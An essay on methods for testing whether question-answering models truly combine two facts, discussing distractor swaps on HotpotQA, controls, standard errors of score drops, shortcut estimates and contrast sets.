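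A new paragraph can support a second correct answer, in which case a model that gives that answer loses points unfairly. It may also contain the expected answer in an unrelated context, such as a description of another university in the city where Ralph Hefferline taught, and a model that takes the answer from there gets credit it didn't earn. Searching for the answer's exact words misses paraphrases, so *The First Drop of Ink* used a language model to check every hard distractor and dropped any that gave the answer in any form. That check does not catch a second defensible answer, like the arena for the Lewiston Maineiacs' playoff games, so someone has to read the paragraphs to find those.

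The swap should also preserve the number of paragraphs and the length of the text. The same researchers made all their distractors about 100 to 150 tokens long, and they found that removing distractors from long texts helped mainly by shortening them. A swap that lengthens the text could lower a score even if the new paragraphs offer no misleading answer. Bhuiya and colleagues ruled this out for their false chains, whose paragraphs were shorter than the originals, averaging 81 words compared with 96. The gold paragraphs should stay in the same positions, since moving them changed scores by about 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' longer texts.

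Finally, the new paragraphs should not have a style or title that lets a model reject them without using the question. AddDoc's companion paragraphs address the problem with titles, but its strange sentences can still give the distractors away. An experimenter can check for such giveaways by training a model to find the gold paragraphs without seeing the question, as Trivedi and colleagues did for MuSiQue. If that model does better on the new set than on the old one, the new distractors are easier to recognise, and the swap may underestimate how much a model depends on the shortcut.

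A model's score may also fall merely because the new distractors lead it to phrase correct answers differently. In a sample of 200 HotpotQA answers, *The First Drop of Ink* found 36 that were right in meaning but failed string matching, such as "3" instead of "three". The researchers instead used a language model as a judge, and it wrongly rejected 17 of 400 answers that they checked by hand.

### Four explanations of a lower score

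Suppose a model first answers the Lomako question correctly, but gives the antelope's former name once a paragraph about the antelope is present. The model may have skipped the first hop and looked for any renamed animal. It may have learned in training to reject the usual distractors, which the antelope paragraph does not resemble. The new text may be so confusing that people would make the same mistake. Or the paragraph may mention that the Lomako reserve also protects the antelope, which would make the answer defensible.

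| Explanation of the fall | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost a shortcut | Count which paragraphs the new wrong answers come from | Most come from paragraphs that fit the shortcut |
| The distractors are unfamiliar | Draw a second random set; retrain on the new kind | Random sets cost as much as targeted ones; the score returns after a little training |
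| The task is harder for any reader | Have people answer both versions | People lose about as much as the model |
| The swap spoiled the answers | Check a sample by hand | Wrong or ambiguous answers are common enough to explain the fall |

A second random redraw checks whether the procedure is stable, since two sets drawn in the same way should give nearly the same score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one model, where no true difference exists. A random set also provides a baseline for a targeted swap. If random paragraphs lower a model's score by 8 points and paragraphs about renamed animals lower it by 20, the competing answers account for the other 12 points.

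This is harder to arrange for HotpotQA because its distractors were the top results of a search, so any replacements come from further down the list. An experimenter could avoid the problem by retrieving sixteen paragraphs per question, randomly splitting them into two sets of eight, and training the model on sets made the same way.

For the retraining test, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) recommends using a small number of the new examples, because a large number can teach a model new patterns. Liu and colleagues tried this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence had lowered the scores, but training one model on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap. They conclude that the original training data lacked variety. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped, which suggests a weakness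 in the models themselves.

On a set of arithmetic problems, the models recovered fully but got worse on the original test. They probably had not learned arithmetic from so few examples, since three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the new problems. Min, Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they retrained single-paragraph BERT, which regained two thirds of its loss but dropped 8 points on the original distractors. Jiang and Bansal's baseline regained 70% of its loss and dropped less than one point on the original distractors. Both groups used far more than a small number of new examples, so their results do not show how quickly the models adapted.

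Human scores matter because Ho and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that should mislead models but not people. If there are no human scores, a model that never trained on the original distractors can partly substitute for them. Perez and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained only on single-hop questions, lost 0.2 points on Min, Zhong and colleagues' set of redrawn distractors. If the new distractors had spoiled the answers or made the text harder in general, RoBERTa's score should have fallen too, so neither problem is likely to explain much of the 22 points that BERT lost on that set.

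A hand audit needs a fairly large sample to be informative. If a share $p$ of the examples is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in $n$ examples is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls below 5% when $p$ is larger than about $3/n$. Ruling out a fault rate above 1% takes about 300 clean examples, six times as many as Jiang and Bansal checked. Faults can be common. Bhuiya and colleagues had to discard 13 of the 132 examples in one group.

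Counting how many errors come from the new paragraphs is most informative when the experimenter replaces only some of the distractors. After a full swap, eight of the nine paragraphs other than the one with the answer are new, so a model choosing among those nine at random would still draw 89% of its errors from new paragraphs. With AddDoc's four fakes, chance would give 44%, and the 96.3% that Jiang and Bansal found is well above that.

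None of the four main studies ran every control.

| Study | Second random redraw | Retraining | People on the new set | Hand audit | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min, Zhong and colleagues (redraw) | No | No | No | None reported | No |
| Min, Wallace and colleagues (adversarial selection) | No | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| Jiang and Bansal (AddDoc) | No | Yes | No | 50 examples | Yes |
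| Bhuiya and colleagues (false chains) | No | No | Yes, but only with selected lines and without a comparison | 232 examples | No |

Min, Wallace and colleagues tested people with a gold paragraph removed, but not with the distractors replaced. The lack of a human comparison matters most for the false chains, because their paragraphs differ from the right ones only in details that a hurried person might also overlook.

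### The error of the measured fall

Let $s_i^{\text{old}}$ and $s_i^{\text{new}}$ be a model's scores on question $i$ with the old and new distractors, each between 0 and 1. The fall is the average of the differences $d_i = s_i^{\text{old}} - s_i^{\text{new}}$ over all $n$ questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to compute the standard error of such an average for two models that answer the same questions. The calculation is the same for one model on two sets of distractors:

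$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The main studies report average scores but not this standard deviation, so a reader has to assume a value. Suppose it is 0.45. For the 15.65-point fall of Jiang and Bansal's baseline, that would mean about 19% of questions went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right.

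| Questions | Standard error | Margin for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7,405 | 0.5 points | ± 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | ± 2.0 |
| 200 | 3.2 points | ± 6.2 |

On the full development set, chance therefore cannot explain a fall of 15 or 20 points, but it could explain a smaller fall on a small sample. Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 250 questions, some with two fake paragraphs and some with four. If half the questions had two fakes, the standard error for that half would be 4.0 points. The measured fall with two fakes was 7.2 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance, though the standard error may be smaller for a model that gets most questions right.

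Pairing the scores makes the test more precise because hard questions tend to be hard with either set of distractors, and subtracting one score from the other for each question removes this shared difficulty. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference between the baseline's two scores would be 0.8 points on the full set and 4.7 on 200 questions.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, which adds another source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of many models, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question makes small differences easier to detect. On a programming test with 164 problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired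 comparison, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

Testing 200 questions with five distractor sets each gives 1,000 scores, but the five scores for one question tend to rise and fall together. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is probably too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this problem by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for that would raise the standard error on 7,405 questions from 0.5 to about 1 point, which matters only for small falls in score.

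### Average score or right every time

With several distractor sets, an experimenter can report the average score or the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every set. If $s_{ir}$ is 1 when the answer to question $i$ is right with set $r$ and 0 otherwise, the two measures for $R$ sets are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_{ir}, \qquad \text{right every time} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{r}\, s_{ir}$$

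A model's average score across distractor sets can differ greatly from the share of questions it answers correctly with every set. Suppose a model scores 80% with each of five sets. If it fails the same questions each time, it answers 80% of the questions correctly with every set. If its failures are independent, that share is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it fails a different fifth of the questions with each set, the share is zero.

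Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, used both measures. They added irrelevant sentences, one at a time, to 100 school mathematics problems. For example, they might add the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. The models solved every altered version of at most 18% of the problems they had solved in their original form.

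That figure may be less bad than it sounds, because each problem was tested in about 40 versions. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 4% per version would produce it. The share of questions answered correctly with every distractor set can only fall or stay level as sets are added, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many sets were used.

Still, the share of questions a model answers correctly with every distractor set is the better measure of whether it takes both hops, since a model that does should be right with any valid set. To allow for random slips, an experimenter can run the model five times on one unchanged set. If the model is right all five times on 70% of questions with the same set, but on only 40% with five different sets, the 30-point difference is due to the distractors.

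### How many correct answers relied on the shortcut

A fall in score does not directly measure the share of correct answers that came from a shortcut, because a model that uses one can still guess right after the swap. The following illustrative estimate uses the exact match scores of Jiang and Bansal's baseline.

Let $A$ be the score before the swap and $B$ the score after it, and suppose a share $q$ of the correct answers relied on the shortcut. With four fakes, the shortcut leads to five candidates. If the model then guesses evenly, it is still right one time in five, and if all its other correct answers survive,

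$$B = A(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{5}Aq, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{A-B}{0.8\,A} = \frac{42.32-26.67}{0.8\times 42.32} \approx 0.46$$

About 46% of the correct answers would then have relied on the shortcut. Since the fakes affect only bridge questions, the share among correct bridge answers would be about 59% if the baseline was equally accurate on both question types.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Let $g$ be the chance that a model using the shortcut still picks the right answer, and $c$ the share of its other correct answers that it loses through confusion or spoiled labels. Then

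$$q = \frac{(1-c) - B/A}{(1-c) - g}$$

| Chance of still picking the right answer ($g$) | No other answers lost ($c=0$) | 10% lost | 20% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| 1 in 5 | 46% | 39% | 28% |
| 1 in 2 | 74% | 67% | 57% |

$g$ could be above one in five because AddDoc's fakes are strange, and a model might pick the natural paragraph without checking the first hop. It could be below one in five if some feature of the fakes makes the model more likely to pick them. Human scores and a hand audit would help narrow down $c$. The formula also ignores questions that the model got wrong before the swap and right after it. If those added 2 points to the new score, the estimate of 46% would rise to 52%.

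The standard error of the fall adds only about 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty to $q$, so testing more questions would hardly reduce the uncertainty. The formula also treats every answer as either relying on the shortcut or not, whereas a model may weigh several cues at once. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to serve as a measurement, but it shows that the share relying on the shortcut can be well above the 37% of its score that the baseline lost.

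### Is the original score inflated?

Yun and colleagues argue that shortcuts inflate the scores of language models. In their example, a model correctly answered "Hancock County" when asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in, using a paragraph that says the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County. But when asked where Dismore was born, the model labeled the question unanswerable. It had evidently matched the word "county" without identifying Greenfield as his birthplace. Such an answer should not count if HotpotQA is meant to measure the ability to combine two facts.

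Others could reply that choosing the only paragraph that fits is sound reading. A reader of the Lomako question knows that one of the ten paragraphs contains the answer. If only one describes an animal with a former name, the answer must be there, and the reader doesn't need to check the reserve. People seem to do this too, since the graduate students tested by Min, Wallace and colleagues lost only 5 points without the first-hop paragraph. By this argument, the test was badly designed and the model's approach was sound.

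Both sides can accept the same experimental results, because they disagree about what the score is supposed to measure. Single-paragraph BERT's 67 F1 is an accurate measure of how often it finds the right answer among HotpotQA's ten paragraphs, but far too high as a measure of how often it combines two facts, which it cannot do at all. A model that can combine two facts may also answer from one when that is enough, and still combine them when the question requires it.

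A developer may also want to use the score to predict how well a model will do elsewhere, such as in a search tool. The argument from elimination is weaker there, because it assumes that the answer is among the paragraphs and that only one of them fits. A search for "former name" and "animal" might return a dozen renamed animals, or none from the right reserve. Bhuiya and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that anyone who credits a model with multi-hop reasoning should expect it to handle unusual cases as well as typical ones.

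The plain redraw is a problem for the defence of the original score. Min, Zhong and colleagues did not look for competing answers, and RoBERTa trained only on single-hop questions lost almost no points on their set, so the right paragraph was probably still the best fit in most cases. A model that relied on sound elimination should therefore have kept most of its score, but BERT lost a third. Much of BERT's original score must have depended on something less reliable, such as learned patterns for rejecting the usual distractors.

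The swap can also change which system scores higher. SAE led the single-hop RoBERTa by 13.5 points on the original distractors but trailed it by 3.9 on the redrawn ones. This is a reason to distrust the original scores even when they are used only to rank systems.

### Why passing a swap proves little

A model that keeps its score has resisted one set of distractors. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, explain that tests of this kind can reveal a weakness but cannot confirm a skill, because no one can write every variation of an example and a model may fail on one that the test left out. Llama 2, for example, lost nothing to AddDoc's fake paragraphs but lost 12 to 15 points to Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains.

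A small test can also miss a real fall. With 200 questions and a margin of 6 points, a measured fall of zero is compatible with a true fall of 5. To show that a model is unaffected, an experimenter should first decide how large a fall would be negligible, then test enough questions to rule out a larger one. Llama-2-13B's score rose by 1.4 points with AddDoc's fakes on 2,000 questions. Assuming the same spread as before, that rules out a fall of more than about 0.6 points, so the model passed this test.

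Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) make a similar point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* about tests that hide part of the input. They added a code word to each sentence in a pair, chosen so that the two words together revealed the answer but neither did alone. A model given both sentences can use the code words to score perfectly without understanding either sentence, but a test that gives the model only one sentence cannot detect this shortcut.

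HotpotQA could contain such a pattern. Its gold paragraphs for bridge questions come from linked articles, so one often mentions the title of the other. A model could look for two paragraphs linked this way and take an answer of the right type from one of them. It would use both paragraphs but ignore the relation the question asks about. Testing a single-paragraph reader would not reveal this shortcut, and replacing the distractors with unconnected paragraphs leaves it intact. Bhuiya and colleagues' linked fakes would interfere with it, which may be one reason they misled most of the language models more than unlinked fakes did.

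Another limitation of a distractor swap is that it never changes the right answer, so a model that remembers the answer, or ignores the paragraphs for some other reason, passes every swap. Contrast sets address this limitation. To build them, Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits that usually change the right answer. In one example, a sentence correctly describes a picture of two chow dogs facing each other, and changing the dogs in the sentence to cats makes it false. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, scores on the edited examples were up to 25% lower than on the originals.

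They also advise against choosing the edits based on a model's mistakes, since the test would then reflect that model's quirks. Adversarial selection relies on BERT's mistakes in this way, so a different model might pass because it makes different ones.

For two-hop questions, an experimenter could combine a contrast set with a distractor swap. The text for the Lomako question would include both the bonobo and the antelope, with a former name for each. In the paragraph on the reserve, the protected animal would be the bonobo in one version and the antelope in the other. This first-hop fact would be the only difference between the versions, and it would change the right answer.

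Single-paragraph BERT could not pass because its scores for the two animal paragraphs do not depend on the content of the Lomako paragraph. It would choose the same animal in both versions and be right at most once. A model that guessed at random between the two names would be right both times in a quarter of cases. A model that relied on memory would answer "pygmy chimpanzee" in both versions and fail the second, so its failure would not show whether it had skipped a hop. Using two invented animals and an invented reserve would avoid this ambiguity.
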